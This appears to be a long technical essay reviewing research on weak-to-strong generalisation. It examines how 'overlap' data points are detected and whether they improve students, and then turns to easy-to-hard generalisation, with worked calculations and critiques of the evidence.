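Real text doesn't come with coordinates for easy and hard features, so a model has to turn it into numbers before the algorithm can use it. With neural networks, Shin and colleagues used last-layer activations, which gave clearer results than the raw inputs. They also replaced the inner product with the absolute cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. They chose it after trying alternatives, including Euclidean distance and the average or median similarity to the hard-only points.

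They don't specify whether the activations in their language-model experiments came from the teacher or the student. The student's are the natural choice, because if the teacher can't represent irony at all, its activations for an ironic review will be no closer to those for hard-only reviews. In another experiment, the activations came from a four-layer network trained on the weak labels.

The hard feature may not stand out even in a strong model's activations. Lampinen and colleagues found that a complex feature may account for only a small part of a network's activations. Suppose the easy feature has size 10 and the hard feature size 1. The overlap point (10, 1) then has a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the hard-only point (0, 1), while the easy-only point (10, 0) has a similarity of 0. The overlap point still ranks higher, but a little noise could reverse the order.

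Shin and colleagues suspect that overlap is a property of the data, and that points detected with one model will therefore be useful for another. To test this, they detected points with the four-layer network and used them to train XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They report a trend similar to their main results. But easy and hard are defined relative to a pair of models, so there must be limits to how well points detected with one model work for others.

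### What the algorithm found

Shin and colleagues ran the algorithm on 19 language datasets and nine datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark in which the teacher combines several rough sources of labels. The table shows the average and standard deviation of each group's size over 20 runs with different random seeds.

| Dataset | Total points | Easy-only | Hard-only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Polarity (product reviews) | 5,000 | 744 ± 94 | 407 ± 29 | 3,850 ± 105 |
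| PAWS (recognising paraphrases) | 5,000 | 1,808 ± 57 | 2,529 ± 42 | 663 ± 43 |
| Anthropic HH (chatbot preferences) | 5,000 | 296 ± 13 | 2,729 ± 69 | 1,976 ± 62 |
| IMDb (film reviews, from WRENCH) | 10,000 | 630 ± 425 | 4,885 ± 3,004 | 4,485 ± 2,621 |

The group sizes changed little between runs on the language datasets but varied greatly on IMDb, so a single run gives a very unreliable estimate of how much overlap IMDb contains.

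Stable results can still be wrong. Nobody has marked which points in these datasets contain both kinds of feature, so Shin and colleagues can't report how many of the detected points are correct. They judge the algorithm by whether the points it selects produce better students, which is a useful but indirect test.

### The guarantee for Gaussian data

Shin and colleagues prove that overlap points tend to score higher than easy-only points if the data follows a simple pattern. They assume that, within each class, each kind of point has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around its own average, with variance c in each of d dimensions. Overlap points share their average easy part with easy-only points and their average hard part with hard-only points. The squared length of that average hard part, m, measures the strength of the hard signal.

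Take one point of each kind from the same class. On average, the overlap point's inner product with the hard-only point is larger than the easy-only point's by m. The probability that the easy-only point nevertheless scores at least as high is at most

exp(−min(3m² / (16dc² + 18cm), m / (8c)))

Suppose m = 4 and c = 0.1. In 10 dimensions, the two terms inside the minimum are 48/8.8 ≈ 5.5 and 4/0.8 = 5, so the bound is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. In 1,000 dimensions, the first term falls to 48/167.2 ≈ 0.29 and the bound rises to about 75%.

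The bound gets worse because every dimension adds noise to the inner product, while the hard signal stays the same. The bound is also pessimistic. In the 1,000-dimensional case, the difference between the two scores has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 4.6. If we treat the difference as normally distributed, the easy-only point scores higher about 19% of the time, which is still a high error rate for a dataset with a fairly strong hard signal.

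The theorem compares two points using a single hard-only point, while the algorithm takes the largest score over all the points it has classified as hard-only. The theorem therefore doesn't give the algorithm's error rate, even on Gaussian data.

The argument for the confidence step uses the earlier assumption that hard-only points have exactly zero in their easy part, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies all of them. But in the Gaussian model, their easy part contains noise, which raises the teacher's confidence above 0.5. A threshold of exactly 0.5 would then miss nearly all of them, so the method depends on change-point detection to find a better one.

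### Choosing between data sources

A developer who can estimate overlap can use the estimates to decide where to collect more data. Suppose several websites offer restaurant reviews and the developer has the budget for 25 batches. Taking every batch from the site that first seemed to have the most overlap would be risky, since its first batch may have been unusual. Dividing the batches equally would waste many of them on sites with little overlap. Shin (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through a Data-Centric Lens*, argues that efficient sources of supervision will become more important as fewer people are expert enough to label difficult data.

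Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying each one against playing the one that seems best. Here, each data source is a machine and its overlap density is the payout.

Shin and colleagues use a standard solution called the upper confidence bound. They take one batch from each source and run the detection algorithm on it. In every later round, they choose the source with the highest value of

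estimated overlap density + √(2 log T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds, n is the number of batches already taken from that source, and log is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as a source supplies more batches.

Suppose T = 25. Site A has supplied nine batches with an estimated density of 0.6, and site B has supplied four with an estimated density of 0.3. Their values are

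- site A: 0.6 + √(6.44 / 9) ≈ 0.6 + 0.85 = 1.45
- site B: 0.3 + √(6.44 / 4) ≈ 0.3 + 1.27 = 1.57

The developer takes the next batch from site B, even though its estimate is lower. If the new batch leaves the estimate at 0.3, B's value falls to about 1.43, so the following batch comes from A.

If the estimates are accurate, the rule soon draws mostly from the better source. With two sources of density 0.9 and 0.1, it takes 21 of the 25 batches from the better one.

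Shin and colleagues also prove a regret bound, which limits how much overlap the developer loses by not knowing the best source from the start. The average shortfall in density after t rounds is at most of the order of

√(K log T / t)

where K is the number of sources. The main step in the proof is short. Suppose every estimate is within its bonus of the true density. The best source's value is then at least its true density, and the chosen source's value is at least as high as that. But the chosen source's value can exceed its own true density by at most twice its bonus. So the developer never chooses a source that falls short of the best one by more than twice the bonus, and the bonus shrinks each time that source is chosen.

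The bound shows that the method works given enough rounds, but it isn't informative for small experiments. With five sources and 50 rounds, the size of one of Shin and colleagues' simulations, the constants in the proof give a limit above 1 on the shortfall in density, which can never be more than 1 anyway.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the detected overlap density is an unbiased estimate of the true density. Suppose the algorithm finds 80% of the overlap points at both sites. At site A, where the true density is 0.5, it also wrongly flags 10% of the other points, so the estimate is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45. At site B, where the true density is 0.3, it wrongly flags half of the other points, so the estimate is 0.24 + 0.35 = 0.59. The developer will come to prefer site B, and further rounds will strengthen that mistaken preference.

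Batches can also be small. In the language experiments, batches averaged from about 12 to 98 examples, depending on the dataset. Two thresholds chosen from a dozen examples are unlikely to be reliable.

### How detection can go wrong

The algorithm treats low confidence as a sign of a hard feature, but a teacher's confidence can be low for other reasons. "We went on Tuesday" contains no useful feature, and "Great food, terrible service" contains two easy features, one positive and one negative. The algorithm would probably label both reviews hard-only and then look for other reviews that resemble them. This could partly explain why it labelled more than half of the points in Anthropic's preference data hard-only. People often disagree about which chatbot answer is better, so some of those comparisons may be ambiguous.

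One such mistake can affect many other points, because the overlap score uses only the closest match. If we add the point (0.2, 0), which has a weak easy feature and no hard one, to the three-point example, the teacher's confidence in it is about 0.65. The best threshold now falls between 0.65 and 0.95, so the algorithm labels the new point hard-only. The easy-only point (1, 0) lies in the same direction as the new point, so their cosine similarity is 1. The true overlap point (1, 1) scores only 0.71, so the algorithm wrongly ranks it below the easy-only point.

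The plain inner product would avoid this mistake, since (1, 0) · (0.2, 0) is 0.2. But inner products grow with vector length. The hard feature in (20, 2) is small relative to the easy one, yet the point's inner product with (0, 1) is 2, twice that of (1, 1). Cosine similarity avoids this second mistake, because it gives (20, 2) a score of about 0.10, compared with 0.71 for (1, 1).

A confident teacher can also be wrong. If the word-reading teacher is confident that any review without a negative word is good, the confidence step won't classify the ironic soup review as hard-only. If the review resembles others that the algorithm has classified as hard-only, it may end up among the overlap points with the wrong label. Since stray hard-only points harm the student much more than a few easy-only ones, a confidence threshold that is too high is probably better than one that is too low.

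The thresholds can also mislead. If confidences are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the best single cut is at 0.75, even though there is no gap there and no reason to think the points form two groups. An algorithm that always makes one cut will divide any dataset into high-confidence and low-confidence points and then find some overlap among the high-confidence ones.

Finally, two points can be similar without sharing the hard feature. The ironic soup review may be closer to a straightforward complaint about cold soup than to an ironic hotel review, because the complaint also mentions soup. Last-layer activations encode much more than irony, and cosine similarity doesn't separate irony from the rest.

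### Replacing the teacher's confidence

Recent work offers better ways to tell when a teacher is reliable. *Trust Functions* trains a small network, called a trust function, to predict whether a weak label is correct, using the teacher's internal activations. Training it requires correct labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same type of question. On multiple-choice questions, a trust function trained on one benchmark and applied to others scored a correct label higher than a wrong one about 92% of the time. The figure was 83% to 84% for mathematics and 91% for chess. Performance fell when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

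In the chess experiments, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters labelled puzzles for larger students. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 37.5% when trained on the labels the teacher was most confident about, 38.1% when trained on a random selection, and 44.1% when trained on the labels with the highest trust scores. A teacher's stated confidence can therefore be almost useless for selecting data, although selecting by confidence gave the best result of the three for a student with 4 billion parameters.

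A trust score could replace confidence in the first step of overlap detection, but it couldn't replace the second step, because a good trust function gives high scores to both easy-only and overlap points. The selected chess puzzles were in fact easier than average.

Another result suggests that the choice of examples matters even when their labels are correct. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but corrected all their labels, the largest student scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% for ordinary training on correct labels. Overlap could explain the difference, but nobody checked for it.

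*Trust Functions* also describes a less arbitrary way to set a threshold, using a small set of correctly labelled examples. Suppose 1,000 of these examples pass a threshold and the weak labels are wrong for 5% of them. A standard statistical bound then gives 95% confidence that the true error rate above that threshold is at most 8.9% (5% + 3.9%). A developer can choose the lowest threshold for which this upper limit is acceptable. The guarantee weakens if the developer tries many thresholds without correcting for the number tried. It also covers only the accuracy of the labels, so it can't help to set the second threshold.

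Checking whether the strong model can already answer a question may also help with ambiguous points. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether a strong model can answer a question correctly. Trained only on ARC, a set of school science questions, the classifier transferred to some extent to reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and mathematics. If the teacher has low confidence but the strong model can probably answer correctly, the point may contain a hard feature. If neither model can, the point may be ambiguous or contain nothing useful.

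### Comparing a point with its neighbours

The recent work most similar to overlap detection comes from biology. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Experts can't check hundreds of thousands of these arguments step by step, so several automatic methods label each step as correct or incorrect. Some ask a language model to judge the step, while others let a model continue from the step and count how often it reaches the known final answer.

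Chan and colleagues give each step two scores. The first measures how much the labelling methods agree, and is 1 minus the variance of their labels. If four out of five methods call a step correct, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the score is 0.84. The second is the average agreement score of the 20 most similar steps. Dividing each score into high and low gives four groups:

| Agreement on the step | Agreement on similar steps | Closest kind of point in Shin and colleagues' scheme |
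|---|---|---|
| High | High | Easy-only |
| High | Low | Overlap |
| Low | High | No clear equivalent |
| Low | Low | Hard-only |

The last column is only an analogy, since Chan and colleagues don't claim to detect easy and hard features. But a step that the labelling methods agree on, surrounded by steps they disagree on, is much like an overlap point. A filter that kept only the most reliable-looking steps would discard such a step. Chan and colleagues instead choose training examples to make the four groups as equal in size as possible.

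Two details of the method could improve overlap detection. First, it averages over 20 neighbours, which makes the score less sensitive to a single misclassified point than using only the closest match. Second, it compares steps only if they concern biologically similar genes, because two steps can use similar wording about unrelated biology. The equivalent for restaurant reviews would be to stop two reviews from counting as similar because both contain the word "soup". This requires knowing in advance which similarities matter, which is harder for irony than for genes.

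Other proposals are less developed. Oh and colleagues suggest that their theory could lead to methods for selecting overlap data, but don't offer one. *The Overlap Paradigm*, a course project that reimplements Shin and colleagues' algorithms, proposes looking for "diverse overlap", where a hard feature appears alongside many different easy ones. This is sensible because a student trained on examples where irony appears only next to the word "terrible" might learn to recognise it only there. The project doesn't report testing the idea.

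### Removing the easy feature

A more direct test for overlap would remove the easy feature and check whether a strong model can still predict the label. It would apply the logic of Shah and colleagues' randomisation test to individual examples:

1. Delete words from a review until the teacher's confidence falls to about 0.5. What remains should contain no easy feature.
2. Give the remaining text to a strong model that can use the hard feature.
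3. If the strong model still confidently predicts the original label, the review is probably an overlap point. If it is now unsure, the review is probably easy-only.

If "Terrible service" is deleted from the longer soup review, the teacher can only guess the sentiment, but a model that can recognise irony can still tell that the review is bad. Deleting "terrible" from "Terrible food" leaves only "food", which doesn't indicate any sentiment. Unlike a similarity score, this test follows directly from the definition of an overlap point.

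The main difficulty is finding a strong model to use in the second step. A student trained on the weak labels may rely on the easy feature and ignore the irony, and the test would then miss the overlap points that matter most. A strong model trained on a few correct labels would work better, but a developer may not have correct labels for the questions of most interest. Deletion also produces unnatural text, which can cause model errors unrelated to the missing feature. Some easy features, such as an angry tone, are spread across a whole review and can't be removed without removing nearly everything else.

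Interpretability tools could in principle avoid deletion by looking for the features inside the models. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. A researcher could look for features that predict the label and appear in both models, and for others that appear only in the strong one. Inputs that activate both kinds would be candidate overlap points. This would identify the hard feature as well as the points that contain it, so a person could check whether it makes sense. But matching features between two models is difficult, and the autoencoder may miss a feature that the model uses. The researcher would also still need some reliable labels to distinguish features that predict the correct answer from those that predict only the teacher's answer.

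## Does more overlap produce better students in experiments?

Experiments on real data mostly fit the prediction that more overlap gives better students. When Shin and colleagues raised the share of detected overlap points in the training data, students generally became more accurate. However, the points they added probably also had more accurate labels than the ones they removed, and none of their experiments on real data separates the effect of overlap from the effect of label accuracy.

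### Varying the share of overlap points

The main experiment covered 19 language datasets and used the same models as EleutherAI's replication, with Qwen1.5 0.5B teaching Llama 3 8B. Shin and colleagues trained linear probes instead of fine-tuning the models, because Burns and colleagues had seen similar trends with both. The teacher trained on one part of each dataset and labelled another. The detection algorithm then divided the labelled points into overlap points and the rest. Shin and colleagues mixed these two groups in different proportions, from no overlap points to only overlap points, and trained a student on each mixture.

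Within each dataset, all the mixtures were the same size, so a student with more overlap points didn't also have more data. The smaller of the two groups, overlap points or the rest, limited that size. On Amazon Polarity, a set of product reviews, the algorithm found about 3,850 overlap points and 1,150 others, so each student trained on about 1,150 of the 5,000 available points.

Because the student was a linear probe, training could only change how much weight it put on features that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining. The experiment therefore tests whether overlap points help a student use hard features that it already represents, which is easier than learning them from scratch.

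A second experiment used the nine WRENCH datasets, where labels come from several rough sources. For restaurant reviews, one source might label any review containing the word "terrible" as bad, and another might label any review containing "delicious" as good. The teacher, a program called Snorkel, estimates how reliable each source is and combines their labels into one. The student was a small four-layer neural network.

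### Three regimes

Shin and colleagues describe three outcomes, which they call the low, medium and high overlap regimes. They illustrate each with one language dataset and one WRENCH dataset. Each percentage in the table is the share of weakly labelled points that the algorithm classified as overlap.

| Regime | Student's accuracy | Language example | WRENCH example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below the teacher's | QuaRTz, 42% | CDR, 26% |
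| Medium | Similar to the teacher's or slightly higher | DREAM, 59% | IMDb, 45% |
| High | Close to the strong ceiling | Amazon Polarity, 77% | Commercial, 72% |

Among these six datasets, those with more overlap have better students. But Shin and colleagues picked them as illustrations, and the datasets differ in other ways. The QuaRTz students, for example, trained on only about 350 data points.

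A conference poster by Shin and colleagues goes further and calls the extent of overlap "predictive" of weak-to-strong generalisation. To support this, they would need to show that overlap density correlates with PGR across all 28 datasets, but they report no such correlation. They plot the results for every dataset but don't count how many fall into each regime or how many show no trend. They also describe the results loosely, saying that the gain follows the overlap share "in general" on the language datasets and that the student overtakes its teacher in "many tasks" on WRENCH.

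The regimes are also difficult to test, because Shin and colleagues define the low regime as having either too few overlap points or a detection algorithm that makes too many mistakes. If a student did badly despite plenty of detected overlap, the researchers could always attribute the result to the algorithm's mistakes.

On some datasets, the range of accuracies was too narrow to show much of a trend. On Anthropic's preference data, every accuracy in the plot was between about 50% and 52%, including the strong ceiling. Even correct labels barely helped the student do better than guessing, so the choice of weak labels couldn't make much difference.

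### Overlap or better labels?

The non-overlap points include hard-only points, on which the teacher does little better than guessing. Replacing hard-only points with overlap points raises both the overlap share and the accuracy of the labels. The more accurate labels would probably help a student even if the "overlap" points contained no hard feature.

How serious this is depends on how many of the replaced points were hard-only. By Shin and colleagues' own counts, hard-only points make up more than half of the non-overlap group on 15 of the 19 language datasets and eight of the nine WRENCH datasets. They don't report how accurate the labels were in each group. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of the points it is confident about and 55% of the hard-only ones. A training set made up entirely of overlap points then has 80% correct labels, while one with no overlap points does worse:

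| Dataset | Hard-only share of non-overlap points | Label accuracy with no overlap points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 90% | 57% |
| DREAM | 75% | 61% |
| PAWS | 58% | 65% |
| Amazon Polarity | 35% | 71% |
| Tennis (WRENCH) | 10% | 77% |

On DREAM, moving from no overlap to full overlap would raise label accuracy by 19 points, which could easily account for a better student.

Tennis comes closest to a clean comparison, because nearly all of its non-overlap points are easy-only. But the number of easy-only points the algorithm found there averaged 680 with a standard deviation of 706, so the results are probably unreliable.

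Another possible explanation is that changing the overlap share also changes how well the training data represents the test data. If the algorithm is right, about 77% of Amazon Polarity is overlap, so a student trained without overlap points has no training examples like most of the test reviews. Students would then improve as the overlap share approached its natural level, whether or not they learned a hard feature.

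PAWS, a test of recognising paraphrases, could help distinguish these explanations. Only 13% of its points are overlap, so a training set made up entirely of them is very unrepresentative. It has about 1,800 easy-only points and 660 overlap points, enough to train one student on each kind with the same amount of data. The teacher should be confident about both kinds, so the labels should be similarly accurate, and experimenters could check this against the correct answers. If the student trained on overlap points did better, especially on questions where the teacher is unsure, that would be much stronger evidence for the mechanism.

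### Evidence from artificial data

Shin and colleagues have made this kind of comparison only on artificial data, in the experiment described earlier that replaced some of the student's overlap points. Replacing them with hard-only points did the most damage, while replacing a few with easy-only points did little. Both kinds of replacement lower the overlap share, but only the hard-only kind also makes the labels less accurate. For small changes in the overlap share, then, most of the harm seems to have come from less accurate labels.

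Accurate labels weren't enough on their own, though, since training students on more easy-only points didn't make them better at classifying hard-only points. In this artificial setting, the student needs overlap points to learn the hard feature, but once it has enough of them, label quality matters more than a somewhat lower share of overlap points. If real data behaves the same way, much of the improvement that Shin and colleagues observed could come from more accurate labels, even though the overlap mechanism is real.

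In the artificial experiments, students improved mainly on hard-only test points, as they should if they had learned the hard feature. More accurate labels alone would probably produce a more even improvement. For the real datasets, Shin and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Scoring the same students separately on test questions where the teacher has low confidence would take little extra work and would help show whether they also learned hard features.

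### A student based on decision trees

Shin and colleagues repeated the WRENCH experiment with XGBoost, which is based on decision trees, as the student. They also ran the detection algorithm on the raw inputs instead of a neural network's activations. The results were noisier, which they attribute to poorer detection, but students still tended to improve with more overlap.

They conclude that the mechanism doesn't depend on neural networks. That may be right, but label accuracy could explain this result as well as overlap does, and the same is true of the earlier result, in which XGBoost learned from points that a neural network had selected. Almost any learning method does better with more accurate labels, and a correct label is correct for every student.

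### Keeping only the confident labels

If only label accuracy mattered, a simpler way to choose training data would be to keep the labels that the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues' teachers were usually right about as often as their confidence implied, so this filtering should have made the labels considerably more accurate, but it stopped helping once the original labels were about 70% to 80% accurate. There are two reasons to doubt that this rules out more accurate labels as the explanation for Shin and colleagues' results.

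The first difference is the amount of data. Burns and colleagues discarded at least 80% of their examples, so the better labels had to make up for a much smaller training set. Shin and colleagues kept the training set the same size while varying the overlap share, so their students got better labels without losing any data.

Many of Shin and colleagues' teachers were weak enough for filtering to be useful. On 11 of the 19 language datasets, every accuracy they plotted was below 75%, including the teacher's and the strong ceiling's. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, every accuracy was below 60%.

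Filtering by confidence may also remove useful overlap points. A review with three negative words and no irony could get a higher confidence score than one with a single negative word and an ironic passage, so keeping only the most confident labels would favour easy-only reviews. Losing overlap points could explain why filtering often failed, but so could simply having less data, and Burns and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations.

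### Choosing between two sources

Shin and colleagues also tested whether their bandit method for choosing data sources leads to better students. They divided each language dataset into two sources, one with a detected overlap density of 0.9 and one with 0.1. They compared the method with random sampling over 25 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

The paper highlights Amazon Polarity and DREAM, where the method generally produced better students than random sampling. The gain on Amazon Polarity was small. When students trained on all the data collected so far, average accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% throughout for both methods.

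A more impressive result on Amazon Polarity came from students trained only on the overlap points that the algorithm had detected in the collected data. Although these students had fewer examples, their lowest average accuracy was above the highest average for students trained on all the data. This is good evidence that selecting these points helps on this dataset, but it doesn't show why, since the algorithm also removes the points with the least reliable labels.

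In a 2025 post, Shin writes that the method "consistently identifies" sources with more overlap on datasets such as these two. But the paper cautions that selection won't always help, particularly when there are few overlap points or detection is very noisy.

The paper doesn't list the datasets where selection failed to beat random sampling, but on several it can't have helped much. For students trained on all the collected data, the averages for both methods differed by little more than a point over the whole experiment on three datasets:

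- Anthropic's preference data
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage
- Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations

Poor detection in small batches may be part of the reason. If the estimates were accurate, the method would take 21 of its 25 batches from the better source, for a combined overlap density of about 0.77. The estimated density reached roughly that level on Amazon Polarity but never rose above 0.36 on HellaSwag. HellaSwag batches contained only about 39 examples, and the algorithm probably set different thresholds for them than for the full dataset.

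### Choosing between five artificial sources

The method did better on artificial data. Shin and colleagues created five sources with overlap densities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.8, and drew 100 points from one source in each of 50 rounds. They compared the method with random sampling and with an ideal strategy that always used the best source. The method selected the best source more often as the rounds went on, and its students became more accurate than those trained on randomly sampled data.

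This was a fairly easy test, since one source had four times the overlap of the next best. It also has the same problem with label accuracy. Half of the non-overlap points in each source were hard-only, so hard-only points made up 10% of the best source and 40% to 47.5% of the others. If the teacher is wrong on 5% of points with an easy feature and half of those without one, about 90% of the labels from the best source are correct, compared with 74% to 77% from the others. Choosing the source where the teacher was most confident, without considering overlap, would probably have led to the same choice.

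### Few independent tests

Nobody else appears to have repeated these experiments and published the results. The results in *The Overlap Paradigm* are Shin and colleagues' own.

Later research has used similar ideas without testing whether more overlap produces better students. In Oh and colleagues' theorem, overlap density has a large effect, but their experiments with dimmed digits varied the number of weak labels, not the share of overlap points. Chan and colleagues don't measure overlap.

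In *Trust Functions*, selected chess puzzles helped even when the labels were correct, so selection can help for reasons other than label accuracy. However, the selected puzzles may have helped because they were easier.

All the direct evidence on overlap density comes from one research group and covers only classification. Its language results come from a single pair of models. The poster lists generative tasks, such as reasoning, as a next step. These would be a harder test because a single answer can contain many steps, only some of which the teacher can judge.

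## Can easy examples with correct labels replace weak labels?

Easy examples with correct labels can replace weak labels if the student already has the ability the task needs and training only has to draw it out. They work less well when the test questions are much harder than the training questions. In some recent experiments, training on easy examples left the student worse than it was before.

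A limited supervisor can label every example, but many of its labels on hard examples will be wrong. Alternatively, it can label only the examples it gets right, which leaves out the hard ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation occurs when a student trained only on these correctly labelled examples still does well on hard ones.

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 restaurant reviews, the word-reading teacher gets 140 labels wrong if it labels everything. If it skips the 200 hard-only reviews, it gets only 40 wrong, but the student never trains on hard-only reviews, which make up a fifth of the reviews it will face.

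A real supervisor also has to identify which examples it labels correctly. Its confidence is an imperfect guide, and Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident labels often didn't help. Most experiments avoid this problem by sorting examples by some measure of difficulty and training on known correct answers to the easy ones.

### What counts as easy?

Researchers have used at least six kinds of measure:

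| Measure | An example is easy if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or expert rating | It suits younger pupils, or experts rate it easy | Models may find different things easy |
| Chess Elo | Weak players usually solve it | It rates the whole puzzle, not just the first move |
| Smallest correct model | Even small models get it right | It requires training models of many sizes |
| Loss | Models predict its label well after little training | It depends on the models chosen |
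| A language model's ranking | The model picks it as the easier of two | Long questions can look harder than they are |
| Item response theory | Most of a large group of models get it right | It reflects that group of models |

The smallest-model measure, which Burns and colleagues used, defines a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided that every larger model does too. If four models of increasing size are tested on a question and only the second gets it wrong, the question's difficulty is the size of the third.

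Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. The resulting difficulty scores bore little relation to human measures of difficulty. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about dams was in the easiest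 tenth.

Human measures of difficulty can also be inconsistent across datasets. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, but at −0.08 on MATH, which contains competition problems. This may be partly because Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of MATH's five levels, which left less variation in difficulty.

Asking a language model to judge difficulty doesn't solve this. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions, its rankings matched the human difficulty levels on MATH fairly well but agreed poorly with other measures on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of difficulty agreed more with each other than with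 how hard people found the questions, and that larger models weren't reliably better at predicting human difficulty.

The right measure of difficulty depends on the purpose. How hard humans find an example determines whether a human supervisor can label it, while how hard models find it probably matters more for what the student can learn from it. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) provides a compromise for six datasets, including chess puzzles. According to Kordi and colleagues, it bases its ratings on models chosen because their difficulty rankings best matched human judgements.

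### Difficulty cutoffs at OpenAI

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles rated below an Elo cutoff, with the correct moves as labels. They tried cutoffs from 800 to 1300 and used 50,000 puzzles for each, except the lowest, where they used 25,000 because there weren't enough puzzles that easy.

Training on even the easiest puzzles improved average accuracy over the untrained model. The gain extended beyond the training range, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But it came only from easy and medium puzzles. On puzzles rated above 2000, the trained models did no better than the untrained one, and sometimes slightly worse.

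On language tasks, they used the smallest-model measure and kept the number of training examples the same at every cutoff. All the labels were correct, so only the difficulty of the training data changed. Allowing harder examples generally made the student more accurate on the full range of test questions. A student therefore tends to be less accurate when its supervisor labels only easy examples, even if the supervisor never makes a mistake.

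Small students' accuracy rose as the training examples got harder, then fell once the examples became too difficult for them to fit. Large students often did well with easy examples alone.

Preliminary results with GPT-4's rankings were more favourable. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of examples generalised very well. Burns and colleagues warn that noise in the rankings could explain this, because the students would have trained on any hard examples that GPT-4 misjudged as easy.

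### Ten easy examples

The most optimistic results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They mainly used Llama 2 70B, a base model, with eight or ten labelled examples in its prompt. Their score is the supervision gap recovered:

(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, for a model given easy examples, hard examples or none. If the model gets 50% untrained, 57% with easy examples and 60% with hard ones, the score is 7/10, or 70%. Its baseline is the student's own accuracy before training, whereas PGR uses the weak teacher's accuracy. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because an untrained strong model can greatly outperform a trained weak one.

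Easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap:

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard examples | Gap recovered, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU (science and maths) | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

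Only the ARC result is precise. The intervals for MMLU and StrategyQA are so wide that neither result differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. Fine-tuning with 160 examples gave similar scores on every dataset except GSM8K, where training on easy data led to lower scores on hard problems.

Ten questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples must mostly have drawn out knowledge the model already had from pretraining. To check whether the examples taught only the answer format, Hase and colleagues tried trivial questions in the same format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so format alone doesn't explain the results. Some of the hard test questions may also have appeared in the pretraining data.

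Larger differences in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples still recovered 57%.

They also ran the experiment closest to the choice between clean easy labels and flawed hard ones. They trained linear probes on high-school (easy) and college (hard) questions from MMLU, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy data gave better accuracy on college questions. If the errors were random, this result probably understates the advantage of easy data, because a real supervisor's mistakes on hard questions are more likely to follow a pattern that the student can copy.

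Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label as an easy one. Under that assumption, spending the same budget on easy examples instead of hard ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not.

### Judging solutions instead of writing them

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator, a model that scores another model's solutions, on labelled steps in solutions to easy problems. They then used it to score attempts at hard ones. They treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one, so they expected an evaluator to cope better with harder problems than a model that writes solutions.

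The evaluator helped most with weighted voting, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem, the evaluator scores them, and the answer with the highest total score wins. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems reached 52.5% across all levels. Its best result with majority voting was 46.0%, using 256 solutions. Weighted voting's advantage was larger on hard problems.

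Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as the reward in reinforcement learning. For a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy was:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions of all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on all problems, with answers only for easy ones | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last row beats ordinary training on all levels, but on the test's roughly 260 hard problems, the gain from 13.7% to 16.0% is only six more correct answers. Another reinforcement learning method also reached 16.0% when it trained on easy problems alone, but fell to 10.7% when it trained on hard ones too. These figures are weak evidence that the evaluator taught the model to solve hard problems. The voting results are more convincing, although voting takes much more computation per answer.

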